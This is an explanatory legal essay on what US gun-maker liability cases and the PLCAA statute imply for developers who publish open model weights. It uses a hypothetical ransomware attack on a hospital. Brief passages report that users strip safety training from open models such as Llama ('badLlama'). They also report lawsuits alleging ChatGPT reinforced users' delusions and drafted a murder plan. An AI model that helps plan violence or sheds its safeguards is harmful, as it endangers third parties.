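# What firearms liability litigation implies for releasing open model weights

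## Background: suing a maker for a stranger's crime, and what publishing weights means

Firearms liability litigation consists of American lawsuits in which victims of shootings, and sometimes cities and states, seek money from the companies that made or sold the guns. For about forty years, plaintiffs have argued that a gun maker should pay when a stranger commits a crime with one of its guns. Since 2005, a federal statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA), has barred most such suits.

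Companies that publish powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar question. A model like the one behind ChatGPT runs on its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a user's prompt. Many developers, the organisations that train models, keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Like a hunting rifle, such a model is lawful and useful but can end up with someone who means harm. Courts have ruled for decades on suits over strangers' gun crimes, but they have had little occasion to rule on similar misuse of AI models. The first large group of suits over AI models, as the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mostly concerns chatbots that allegedly harmed their users.

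### The parts of a claim

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages (money). State law governs most torts, and judges wrote most of that law case by case, so the answer to a new question can differ by state.

Suppose a developer trains a capable model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, then publishes its weights. A stranger downloads the weights, removes that training and uses the model to attack a hospital with ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. The hospital's systems fail, and a patient dies whom the staff would otherwise have saved. The patient's family sues the developer.

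Their most likely claim is negligence, or harm through a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, sets out what a plaintiff has to prove. In the hospital example the family must show that:

1. The developer owed the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards people in the patient's position. A judge decides this point, and without a duty the claim fails.
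2. The developer breached the duty, perhaps by publishing the weights without testing how well the model could break into computers.
3. The breach was a cause in fact of the death, which means that the patient would have lived but for the breach. The comparison is with a careful developer. If careful testing would have led to the same release, or if the attacker would have managed as well with some other tool, the breach made no difference.
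4. The breach was also a proximate cause, one close enough to the death for the law to attach liability to it. Defendants typically answer only for injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.
5. The family suffered damage of a kind that the law compensates.

The last item is why somebody dies in the example. Courts readily hear negligence claims over bodily injury and damaged property, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they are less willing to hear claims over purely financial loss, such as lost revenue. Under this economic-loss rule, as Ramakrishnan describes it, there is no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan applies the rule to a similar case, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Current tort law gives that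 company no remedy against the developer.

If a ransomware attack led only to a ransom payment, some cancelled appointments and a consultant's bill, the hospital's lawsuit could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to guns or AI. The hospital's lawyers might argue that locked files are damaged property, but they would have to win that argument first. If someone died, this problem would not arise, and the family would be in the same position as most people who sue gun makers.

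A negligence claim requires showing that the defendant was careless, whereas under strict liability a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The familiar form is products liability, under which someone injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving carelessness. Courts have justified this partly by arguing that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. Several of the tests for a defect come close to negligence, however, so products liability is less strict than the term "strict liability" implies. It is also unsettled whether software is a product.

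Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote that releasing the most capable models could conceivably qualify, because few firms do it and the harm might be unusually large. But they noted that courts seldom add to the list of such activities, and typically decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable on this basis once it has left the maker's control. Weights that a stranger has downloaded have left the developer's control. For now, ordinary negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers.

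### The stranger's crime

The attacker is most to blame for the patient's death, but the family has a practical reason to sue someone else. Robertson (1992), in *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, observed that violent criminals usually have neither insurance nor money, so their victims look for a person or institution whose carelessness helped make the crime possible. A ransomware gang may well have money, but the family would first have to find the gang, which may be in a country that will not help.

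Robertson identified two defences that recur in these cases and are stronger together. One is that nobody has a general duty to act to protect another person from harm. The other is that the crime is a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it displaces the defendant's carelessness as the legal cause of the injury. In the hospital example, the developer would say that it attacked no one and had no duty to protect the hospital's patients from someone who did.

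The superseding-cause defence can fail when the crime was foreseeable. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, a model jury instruction, quote a decision under which a criminal act cuts off liability unless the hazard was particular and foreseeable and fell on a member of a foreseeable class of people. Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school textbooks, explains a similar rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that rule, a crime does not cut off liability if the likelihood of that crime was the reason the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked in a building plagued by burglars cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

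AI developers would have trouble calling a cyberattack unforeseeable because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, many of them publicly acknowledge that people might misuse their models in serious ways. But van der Merwe and colleagues also call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept", and note that some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse because the judges thought such liability socially undesirable or too hard to administer. A plaintiff can therefore prove that the crime was foreseeable and still lose if the judge finds that the maker owed no duty.

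### From the factory to a criminal

Most guns start out in a regulated chain. Mexico described this chain as a three-tier system when it sued seven American gun makers and a wholesaler in 2021. According to a summary by SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, makers sell to wholesale distributors, distributors sell to retail dealers, and some dealers sell to straw purchasers, who buy guns for other people, often people whom the law forbids to buy them. Everytown Law, which litigates against the gun industry, explains that a straw purchaser signs a federal form certifying that the gun is for the person signing, passes the background check, and then hands the gun over. The false statement is a crime, and a dealer who knows or has reason to know of the lie takes part in it. Sellers learn to watch for signs such as a companion who picks out the gun, or several cheap handguns paid for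 in cash.

The federal firearms bureau measured the routes in ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, which covers 9,708 closed investigations that agents opened between 2017 and 2021. Where agents could identify a route, unlicensed sellers figured in 40.7% of cases and straw purchasers in 39.5%. Thefts from licensed dealers accounted for 17.3%, and licensed dealers who were themselves trafficking for 1.6%. (One case can involve several routes.)

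These are shares of investigations, so they are a weaker guide to where criminals in general get their guns. ATF does not usually investigate thefts from private owners, for instance, so the 7.9% of cases involving such thefts probably understates how common they are. The 1.6% does not measure how much licensed dealers matter. Cases against dealers involved 57 guns on average, compared with 11 for straw purchasers. Straw purchasers, who account for a large group of cases, also usually have to buy from a licensed dealer, who could have refused the sale.

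The chain also leaves records. ATF had enough information to trace 19,674 of the guns that police recovered in these investigations, and it traced nearly 63% of those to a last known buyer. The exception is ghost guns, which people assemble at home, often from kits. Until a 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, sellers offered these kits online with no background check or serial number. A ghost-gun kit is the closest thing in the firearms trade to published model weights, because it can reach a stranger without going through anyone responsible for turning away unsuitable buyers.

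### From an upload to an altered copy

A developer that publishes weights uploads them to an online repository such as GitHub. A user downloads the file and runs the model on hardware they own or rent. The user then has a complete copy, which they can share or fine-tune. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further to add a skill or remove a behavior. The user can publish the fine-tuned version too.

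Users can remove a model's safeguards, the training or filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. When Meta released its Llama models, outsiders soon published "badLlama", a version without the original safeguards. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) estimate in *Open-Access AI* that a determined person could strip such protections for under $200. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist removal, but Ramakrishnan judged in 2026 that they had not yet succeeded and that it was unclear whether they ever would.

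The alternative is closed release, in which users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests, check who is asking, suspend accounts and correct flaws in the model. These safeguards are imperfect, and the UK's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. With open weights, the developer gives up all of them and cannot recall, monitor or patch a downloaded copy. It can publish a safer version and take down the old one, but existing copies stay as they were. It can also write a licence that forbids harmful uses, as Meta did for Llama 3.2, but a person planning to extort money from a hospital is unlikely to obey it.

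The developer has control before the upload. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, train in safeguards, give the weights first to a small group of trusted testers, or decide to keep them. Even careful testing is limited, because people often discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

A gun maker can no more recall a stolen pistol than a developer can recall published weights, but the gun maker goes on selling pistols. It can stop supplying a distributor whose dealers keep selling to straw purchasers, set conditions for the dealers who carry its guns, and change its designs or advertising. A plaintiff can therefore argue that the maker learned of a problem and kept shipping. Against a developer of open weights, most of that argument has to rest on the decision to release the model, made before anyone had misused it. Later evidence of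 misuse bears on the next release, but the developer could have done nothing more about the copies already in circulation.

### Who publishes weights, and what others gain

In 2024 Meta was the best-known publisher of open weights, and Nobel and colleagues also named IBM and the chip company Nvidia as publishers. At the end of 2026 the strongest open weights come from Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by some months. The French company Mistral is another well-known publisher.

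Publishing weights has considerable benefits. Researchers who study how models work inside generally need the weights, and open release gives them to academics as well as to a company's own staff. Small firms can build on a strong model without training one, which may reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. They also avoid the restrictions and price changes of rented access. A hospital running open weights on its own machines can keep its patients' records in the building, while a customer who adapts a closed model through OpenAI's interface has to put its data on OpenAI's servers.

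Nobel and colleagues think enthusiasts overstate some of this. Publishers such as Meta have kept their training data private, so outsiders can adjust a model but cannot rebuild it or fix its deeper flaws. Llama 3.2's licence also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

These benefits affect the legal question because many of the people who enjoy them pay the developer nothing. A court applying negligence can weigh such benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable. Strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm even though it receives only part of the benefit, and Ramakrishnan argues that developers would respond by withholding useful abilities. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should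 pay merely because its model made the theft possible. He also rejects the opposite view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that a developer should never be liable for misuse of its model.

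## The duty to guard against crimes by strangers

If the developer owed the patient no duty of care, it wins the hospital case however careless the release was. Most gun makers that victims sued over careless distribution won on this ground. The plaintiffs claimed that the makers sold guns through channels that let many reach criminals, and that a careful company would have sold them differently. They did not claim that the guns were faulty.

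### Hamilton v. Beretta

The fullest trial of that argument took place in New York. In January 1995, relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers in federal court, and other victims later joined them. One was Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot and permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun, and the friend could not remember how he got it, but other evidence suggested that he bought it from a street seller who kept it in a car trunk and said it came from the South.

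The plaintiffs argued that makers shipped more guns to states with weak gun laws than buyers there wanted, knowing that the surplus would travel to states like New York. They also argued that because makers already controlled how their distributors priced, advertised and displayed guns, makers could have required distributors to supply only dealers with real shops, to train salespeople to recognise straw purchasers, and to limit how many guns one person could buy.

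Seven plaintiffs went to trial against 25 makers. After four weeks the jury found that 15 of the makers had failed to use reasonable care in distributing their guns. It found that nine of those had proximately caused the deaths of two plaintiffs' relatives, but it awarded no damages for the deaths. It awarded $3.95 million to Fox and $50,000 to his mother, against three makers. The trial judge had each of the three pay only in proportion to its share of the national handgun market. Taurus owed $272,000 (6.80%), Beretta $241,000 (6.03%) and American Arms $9,000 (0.23%), so the Foxes could collect about $522,000 of their $4 million.

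The makers appealed, and the federal appeals court asked New York's highest court whether the makers owed the plaintiffs a duty to use reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns, and whether a court could divide liability by market share. In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals unanimously answered no to both questions.

The judges began with the rule that foreseeable harm does not by itself create a duty. A defendant must owe the duty to the injured person, not merely to society, and it usually has no duty to control what other people do, even if it could. The exceptions come from relationships, such as an employer's actual control over an employee or a bus company's duty to protect its passengers. Such relationships also limit how many people can sue. The court cited an earlier case in which the owner of a housing project had let the door locks fall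 into disrepair, and an attacker dragged a passer-by in from the street. The owner had a duty to protect tenants from crime, but the court had refused to extend it to the millions of people who use New York's sidewalks.

The court thought that gun victims were in the passer-by's position. Thousands of them could sue, and several sales, and sometimes a theft, separated a maker from a shooting. The court wanted evidence that the makers were "a direct link in the causal chain" and could realistically have prevented the shootings. Fox could not show that the friend's gun had come from any seller the makers might have supervised.

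The court also objected to the plaintiffs' proposed reforms, which would have cut off many responsible dealers and lawful buyers. The plaintiffs had no statistics showing that some kinds of dealer supplied more crime guns than others. Federal law already required licences and background checks, and the judges were wary of creating a new kind of liability while the country was still debating illegal gun sales.

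Jean Eggen and John Culhane, law professors at Widener University, thought that courts were leaving victims with nothing. In *Gun Torts* (2002), they pointed out that victims often cannot recover from the shooter, and that little regulation governs how companies make and sell guns. A divided Congress had failed to pass new controls even after the Columbine school shooting of 1999. They argued that judges should allow claims for negligent marketing in suitable cases, alongside claims that the design of some types of gun is unreasonable. They disagreed with the New York judges partly about who should act when a legislature does not. The judges took the continuing political debate as a reason to wait, while Eggen and Culhane thought that tort law had an established role in filling such gaps.

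The *Hamilton* court based its answer on the evidence before it and left open whether a duty might arise in a different case, so the decision did not permanently settle the question, even in New York.

### Dividing liability by market share

A plaintiff in a negligence case must normally prove that the particular defendant caused the injury. New York had made an exception for DES, a drug that several companies sold in identical form and that injured people long after they took it. Victims could not tell whose pills had harmed them, and the legislature had revived their expired claims. The court had therefore made each company pay according to its share of the DES market, which was a fair measure of the risk it had created.

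The judges in *Hamilton* refused to extend market-share liability to handguns. Handguns are not identical, and investigators can often identify the calibre and maker of a gun used in a shooting. The companies had also marketed their guns in different ways, so a company with a large market share might have been careful while a smaller one was reckless. The trial judge had estimated the extra risk from careless sales at 33%, but awarded damages as if it were 100%.

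The patient's family would face the same objections if they could not tell which model the ransomware gang had used. Published models differ in their abilities, their safeguards and how their developers test them. A model's download count is a poor measure of how much it adds to the risk of a hospital attack.

### Negligent entrustment

Negligent entrustment is the tort of giving a dangerous thing to someone who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a visibly drunk friend. Courts have held gun sellers liable on this basis.

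The New York court thought the doctrine "might well support" a duty on makers to stop selling to distributors that they knew, or had reason to know, were consistently making substantial sales to gun traffickers. According to federal data for 1998, 1,020 dealers, 1.2% of the total, accounted for over 57% of the crime guns that officials traced to current dealers. Some of these dealers might have been supplying traffickers, but a dealer could also have many guns traced to it because it sold a lot of guns lawfully or had been robbed. The makers did not learn the results of traces, and the plaintiffs' own police experts agreed that makers should not investigate trafficking themselves because they might expose undercover officers. The court added that its view of duty might change if officials one day identified a core group of corrupt dealers.

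The patient's family would have no entrustment claim against a developer that publishes weights to everyone, because the developer does not choose who receives them and knows nothing about most of the people who do. They might have one if the developer had sent the weights to a small group of testers and had reason to know that one of them sold hacking tools to criminals. This is somewhat perverse, because checking who receives a model could give a developer the knowledge that makes it liable, which it would not acquire by letting anybody download the model.

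### The cities' nuisance suits

Cities tried suing gun companies for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. A city could base its claim on the whole flow of illegal guns, without tracing a particular gun to a particular shooting, and could ask a judge to order companies to change how they sold guns.

Chicago and the surrounding county sued 18 makers, 4 distributors and 11 dealers, claiming more than $433 million for police work, medical care and prosecutions between 1994 and 1998. Undercover officers had visited the dealers' stores, and the city said they found the dealers willing to sell to people who plainly meant to break the law. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the case.

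The court held that a business in a heavily regulated industry creates a public nuisance only if it breaks a law, is otherwise negligent, or is regulated by an invalid law. The city had not identified any specific violations by the gun makers and distributors, so its case against them depended on whether they had a duty. The judges accepted that criminals would obtain guns and that deaths were "inevitable", but they found no duty. They reasoned that changing how the industry did business would be an immense burden and that the benefits were speculative, since criminals could get guns that other companies had made.

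The court cleared the dealers for similar reasons. If these dealers stopped selling, others would make the same sales, and criminals would perhaps pay a little more or travel a little further. The illegal market resulted from the combined crimes of many people whom the dealers did not control, and the judges considered it too remote from any dealer's lawful sales. But they rejected the argument that a seller automatically escapes liability once a gun leaves its hands. Under Illinois law, the seller's lack of control at the time of the injury is one of several factors.

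Ohio's highest court had taken a different view in *City of Cincinnati v. Beretta U.S.A. Corporation* (2002). The gun companies relied on the rule that nobody has to control a stranger without some special relationship. The court said the rule did not apply because the city was accusing the companies of their own carelessness, in distributing guns in a way that created an illegal market and led to foreseeable injuries. The court also found it irrelevant that the companies had no control over a gun when someone fired it, because the city alleged that they controlled the creation and supply of the illegal market.

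Indiana's highest court followed in 2003. Gary had sued eleven makers, a wholesaler and five retailers. It said that between 1997 and 2000 police had recovered 2,136 handguns used in crimes, 764 of them sold by the retailers in the case. As in Chicago, undercover officers had visited dealers. One would tell the clerk that he could not lawfully buy a gun, and a second would then buy one for him while the clerk looked on. The city alleged that the makers knew a small percentage of dealers accounted for a large share of illegal sales and kept supplying those dealers.

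In *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson Corp.*, the court held that anyone who has custody of a gun must take reasonable care to keep it away from people known to be dangerous, and that this duty applied to every company in the chain of distribution. The makers could meet it by no longer doing business with the few dealers near Gary who were known for unusually many illegal sales. But the court warned that the city might face "major, perhaps insurmountable, obstacles" in proving its damages.

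Part of the disagreement between these courts is procedural. *Hamilton* came after a full trial, and the plaintiffs lost partly because they had not proved enough. The Ohio and Indiana courts were deciding only whether the suits could go forward, a stage at which a court must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. But the Chicago suit was also at this early stage, so the Illinois judges disagreed with the Ohio and Indiana courts about the law itself.

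Neither of the suits that survived produced a judgment against the industry. Ohio's legislature amended its product liability statute in 2005 and 2007, limiting suits under judge-made law, and Court News Ohio lists the Cincinnati decision among the rulings that led to the amendments. The Gary suit lasted much longer but never reached a jury, and ProPublica described it as the last of its generation. In 2024 Indiana passed a law that lets only the state's attorney general bring such cases, and made it retroactive to 27 August 1999 so that it would cover Gary's. The trial judge refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the retroactive law would violate the city's vested rights, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana Supreme Court declines to reopen Gary lawsuit against gun manufacturers*. An appeals court reversed 3–0 in December 2025. "Unfair as it may appear," the judges wrote, the legislature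 was entitled to make the law retroactive. Davies (2026), in *Gary's 27-year lawsuit against gun industry dies with Indiana Supreme Court decision*, reported that the state's highest court voted 4–1 in May 2026 not to hear the city's appeal, and gave no reasons.

### The hospital example under these rulings

The judges disagreed about several things that would matter to the patient's family.

Foreseeability is the easiest for the family to show and the least useful on its own. The New York and Illinois judges both accepted that gun crime was predictable and still found no duty. A developer may have more specific knowledge than a gun maker, since its own tests may show that the model can break into the kind of system that hospitals use. That would help the family in Indiana, where the court asked whether harm was foreseeable enough and serious enough that the business should pay for it. In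 New York, the family would need to show more than foreseeability.

The family would have trouble in New York because the developer has no control over a ransomware gang and no relationship with the patient. They would do better to follow the Ohio court and base their claim on the developer's own decision to publish the weights. This argument seems stronger against a developer than against a gun maker. Several companies and a buyer usually make their own decisions between a pistol's manufacture and a shooting, and the New York court relied on that distance. Between the upload and the attack, there may be nobody except the attacker and the website that hosts the file. If somebody else stripped the safeguards and posted the altered version, the developer could point to another person in the chain, though a fairly predictable one.

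Open-weight models have no equivalent of the rogue dealer. Gary's case depended on a small group of sellers whom gun makers could cut off without affecting anyone else, and the New York court said that evidence of such a group might change its mind. When a developer publishes weights, the same file goes to hospitals, students and criminals, so the developer can withhold it from all of them or from none. The New York judges objected to measures that would stop lawful sales along with unlawful ones, and a duty not to publish would likewise block every user, lawful or not. But a gun maker can also argue that licensed dealers are responsible for checking buyers, while a developer that publishes weights cannot, because nobody else checks the users.

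The fear of limitless liability applies at least as strongly to AI. The New York court cited 7,402 handgun murders from 1998 as a sign of how many people might sue. One gun can injure only so many people, but any number of gangs can copy the same weights and use them to attack hospitals. The Indiana court answered this worry by noting that a manufacturer can add the cost of the harm to the price of its product, but a developer that gives its weights away has no price to raise. The family could propose a narrower duty, perhaps limited to the kinds of attack that the developer's own tests had shown the model could carry out. That would still leave many possible plaintiffs, but it would give a judge a way to limit liability.

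Existing regulation also influenced the courts that ruled for the gun industry. The New York and Illinois judges could say that legislatures were already dealing with the problem. Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of AI models before their release "anemic", and expects tort law to be the main way they are governed until that changes. A developer would have trouble persuading a judge to stay out because detailed rules already cover the release of weights.

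Given these rulings, the family would probably lose in New York or Illinois but would have a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss under the reasoning of the Ohio and Indiana courts. Courts in most states that had considered the question by 2001 agreed with New York's.

### How much care a release requires

If a judge does find a duty, the next question is whether the developer was careless. A common way to think about this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

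B < P × L,

where B is the burden, P the probability and L the loss.

Suppose a serious attack on a hospital system would cause $200 million of harm, counting the deaths, and that the developer could remove the extra risk that its release creates by spending $2 million on testing and changes to the model. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

| | No similar model is available | Similar models are already available |
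|---|---|---|
| Amount the release adds to the chance of an attack | 3 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Expected loss from the release | $6 million | $0.4 million |
| Is it negligent to skip the $2 million precaution? | Yes | No |

The loss and the precaution are the same in both columns, but the answer changes because an attacker who already has a similar model gains little from another one. The Illinois court made much the same argument when it said that other dealers would replace the sales of those it was asked to restrain. The threshold is a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of the loss, where the expected loss equals the $2 million cost of the precaution.

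This favours developers that publish after their rivals. A developer whose model is well ahead of every other published model is closer to the left-hand column, though its lawyers could still argue that the gang might have tricked a closed model into helping. If several developers publish similar models at about the same time, the argument from substitutes lets each truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing, even if the releases together made attacks much more common.

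The table also assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevented only a quarter of the extra risk, it would be worth $1.5 million in the left-hand column, and the developer could reasonably skip it. This matters for open weights because users can easily remove many safeguards. Withholding the weights would prevent more of the risk, but the burden would be larger because it would include the benefits lost to researchers, small firms and other users. If those benefits came to $10 million, publishing would be reasonable even with an expected loss of $6 million. But if the model could help with many attacks over several years, the expected loss would have to include all of them, which could make publishing unreasonable.

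In a real case, both sides would argue about P with little data. The developer is best placed to improve the estimate by testing its model before release. But Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, because what they find could help a plaintiff. A jury can still find that a developer should have known about a danger it avoided looking for, but this is harder for a plaintiff to prove without test results.

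### Suits over violence by AI users

The first suits over AI users who hurt other people concern chatbots that companies host themselves. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in California in December 2025, the bank is suing as executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in Connecticut. It alleges that OpenAI's ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him.

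The largest group of suits follows a mass shooting in February 2026 at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Teachers, students and a principal sued OpenAI in federal court in California on 2 September, alleging that the company knew from the suspect's messages to ChatGPT that an attack was coming and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's government sued later that month, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the messages as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

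OpenAI has responded much as gun makers did. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September. OpenAI is also defending suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In one of them, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reported another federal suit, filed by an injured victim.

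The plaintiffs in these cases have an argument that gun victims lacked, because ChatGPT users type their thoughts into OpenAI's computers, while a pistol maker never hears from the person who fires the pistol. California's highest court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient, a kind of relationship that the New York court had in mind. Whether a chatbot company has a similar relationship with its users is a new question, but if the allegations about Tumbler Ridge are true, OpenAI at least had a warning that the user was dangerous.

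None of these suits concerns a model that the user had downloaded, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether a developer is liable for a crime committed with published weights. The Tumbler Ridge theory would not fit such a case. OpenAI holds the gunman's chat history, and the province's attorney general says the company has refused to hand it over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). A developer of open weights would have no such record of the ransomware gang's use, so the family would have none to show a jury.

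The developer would argue that this fully answers the claim, since it cannot have a duty to warn of a plan it never saw. The family would reply that the developer knew before publishing that it would never see any user's plans, and that a careful company would have considered this when deciding what to publish. If courts accepted only the developer's argument, a company that watches for dangerous users could be liable for ignoring what it found, but could avoid that liability by giving up the ability to watch.

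## The federal immunity statute for gun makers and its exceptions

The judges in New York and Illinois who refused to impose a duty on gun makers were reluctant to make policy while legislatures were still debating gun sales. Congress settled much of that debate in the industry's favour with PLCAA, which became law on 26 October 2005. The Act applies to suits pending at the time as well as new ones.

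### Why Congress passed it

Gun companies had won most of these suits but were still defending many. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes litigation by plaintiffs representing 30 states, and by cities such as New Orleans, Atlanta and Detroit. In 2003 a federal judge in New York found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, but he dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the civil rights organisation NAACP, lacked standing (the legal right to sue). The same year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let victims of a 1999 shooting in Los Angeles go ahead with negligence and nuisance claims against Glock, a distributor and a Chinese manufacturer.

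Supporters of the bill argued that companies selling a lawful product, in a trade that federal and state law already regulated heavily, should not be liable for other people's crimes. In the Act's findings, Congress called it "an abuse of the legal system" to hold a whole industry liable for harm caused solely by others. Supporters also warned that legal costs would raise the price of guns and that a single successful suit might destroy the industry. Congress also objected to courts making the rules, writing that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might extend liability in ways that no legislature had contemplated.

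Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that ordinary tort law can hold a company liable for its own negligence even when somebody else is also to blame. She said the bill would give gun companies an immunity "no other industry in America has today". Opponents also thought the industry was exaggerating its burden. They said that 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. Most of those companies were privately owned, so outsiders could not check what they had spent on lawyers.

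The companies stood to lose more than the count of 57 suits suggests, since a single city could seek hundreds of millions of dollars. But the victims who won at trial in *Hamilton* were awarded far less, and they lost that award on appeal. The statute's supporters had a better argument about legal fees, which a company pays even when it wins, though Congress did not have the companies' accounts and had to rely largely on unverified claims about the size of those fees.

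Senator Carl Levin proposed an exception for suits where a company's gross negligence or recklessness was a proximate cause of a death or injury. The bill's supporters said this would "gut" it, and the final version left the exception out. The bill's sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, still denied that it gave the industry immunity, arguing that a company that broke the law would remain liable. Most victims therefore have to show that a company broke a particular kind of law, even if they can prove it was extremely careless.

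Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal all or part of PLCAA in every Congress since 2013, without success. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study by Mark Gius that found the Act increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on sales of long guns. Such an effect is hard to isolate because the Act took effect nationwide all at once and many other things influence handgun sales.

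### Who and what the Act protects

PLCAA bars a "qualified civil liability action", meaning a suit against a maker or seller of a "qualified product", or against a trade association, over harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product by the plaintiff or someone else. The bar applies in state and federal courts, to governments as well as individuals, and to suits seeking fines or court orders as well as damages. In a suit filed in 2000, New York City asked only for a court order changing how gun companies did business, not for damages, and PLCAA still ended the case.

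The statute's stated purpose is to stop suits over harm "solely caused" by criminals, but its definition of a barred suit omits the word "solely." If the harm resulted from a crime, the bar applies even where the company may have contributed. Victims who also blamed the companies' own carelessness could say that the stated purpose never described their claims, even if the definition bars them.

When the Los Angeles victims' case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court held in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) that PLCAA barred their suit against Glock and its distributor. On 10 August 1999 Buford Furrow, illegally carrying at least seven guns, had shot three young children, a teenager and an adult at a Jewish community centre's summer camp, then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The victims alleged that gun companies deliberately made and sold more guns than lawful buyers wanted, to profit from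 resales to illegal buyers. The judges observed that without Furrow's crimes there would have been no damages and no claim.

The victims could still sue the Chinese manufacturer, China North Industries, because it had no federal licence. PLCAA protects federally licensed manufacturers, importers and dealers, as well as businesses that sell ammunition. Glock and China North faced the same allegations over the same shooting, and the court did not compare their conduct.

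A "qualified product" is a gun, ammunition, or a component part of either, that has moved in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress did not mention accessories, so lawyers can argue about items that clip on and off a gun. Knighton (2026) reported in *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* that a judge held in October 2026 that the Act does not protect magazines, the containers that feed cartridges into a gun. Other judges may disagree, but if they follow the ruling, a company that sells both rifles and magazines could be immune for one product and liable for the other in a suit over the same shooting.

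New York City also argued that Congress had no power to pass PLCAA. It said that Congress could regulate trade but not lawsuits, and that by ordering courts to dismiss pending cases it was doing the judges' job. It also said that the Act interfered with how states divide power, by making an exception for violations of state statutes but not of rules made by state judges, and that it denied people access to the courts. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected all four arguments in 2008. On the last, it reasoned that the right to go to court protects people who have a legal claim, and that a legislature may abolish a type of claim. Congress could presumably pass a similar law for AI developers, whose business also crosses state lines.

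### The six exceptions

PLCAA leaves six kinds of suit alone:

1. A suit against someone convicted of transferring a gun knowing that the recipient would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime. The plaintiff must be a person whom the recipient's crime directly harmed.
2. A suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence per se, which means using the breach of a safety law as proof of carelessness.
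3. A suit over harm that a maker or seller proximately caused by knowingly violating a state or federal statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of the product. This is the predicate exception.
4. A suit for breach of contract or warranty in connection with buying the product.
5. A suit over death, injury or property damage that resulted directly from a defect in design or manufacture, when someone was using the product as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. If a deliberate act that was a crime caused the gun to fire, the Act treats that act as the only proximate cause.
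6. A suit by the US Attorney General to enforce federal gun laws.

Several of these exceptions are of little use to most people shot by a criminal. They had no contract with the gun company, and they cannot bring a case that belongs to the Attorney General. The defect exception excludes most shootings because the shooter usually fired the gun deliberately and unlawfully. The Illinois Supreme Court applied that limit even to a shooting by a 13-year-old who thought the gun he fired at a friend was unloaded.

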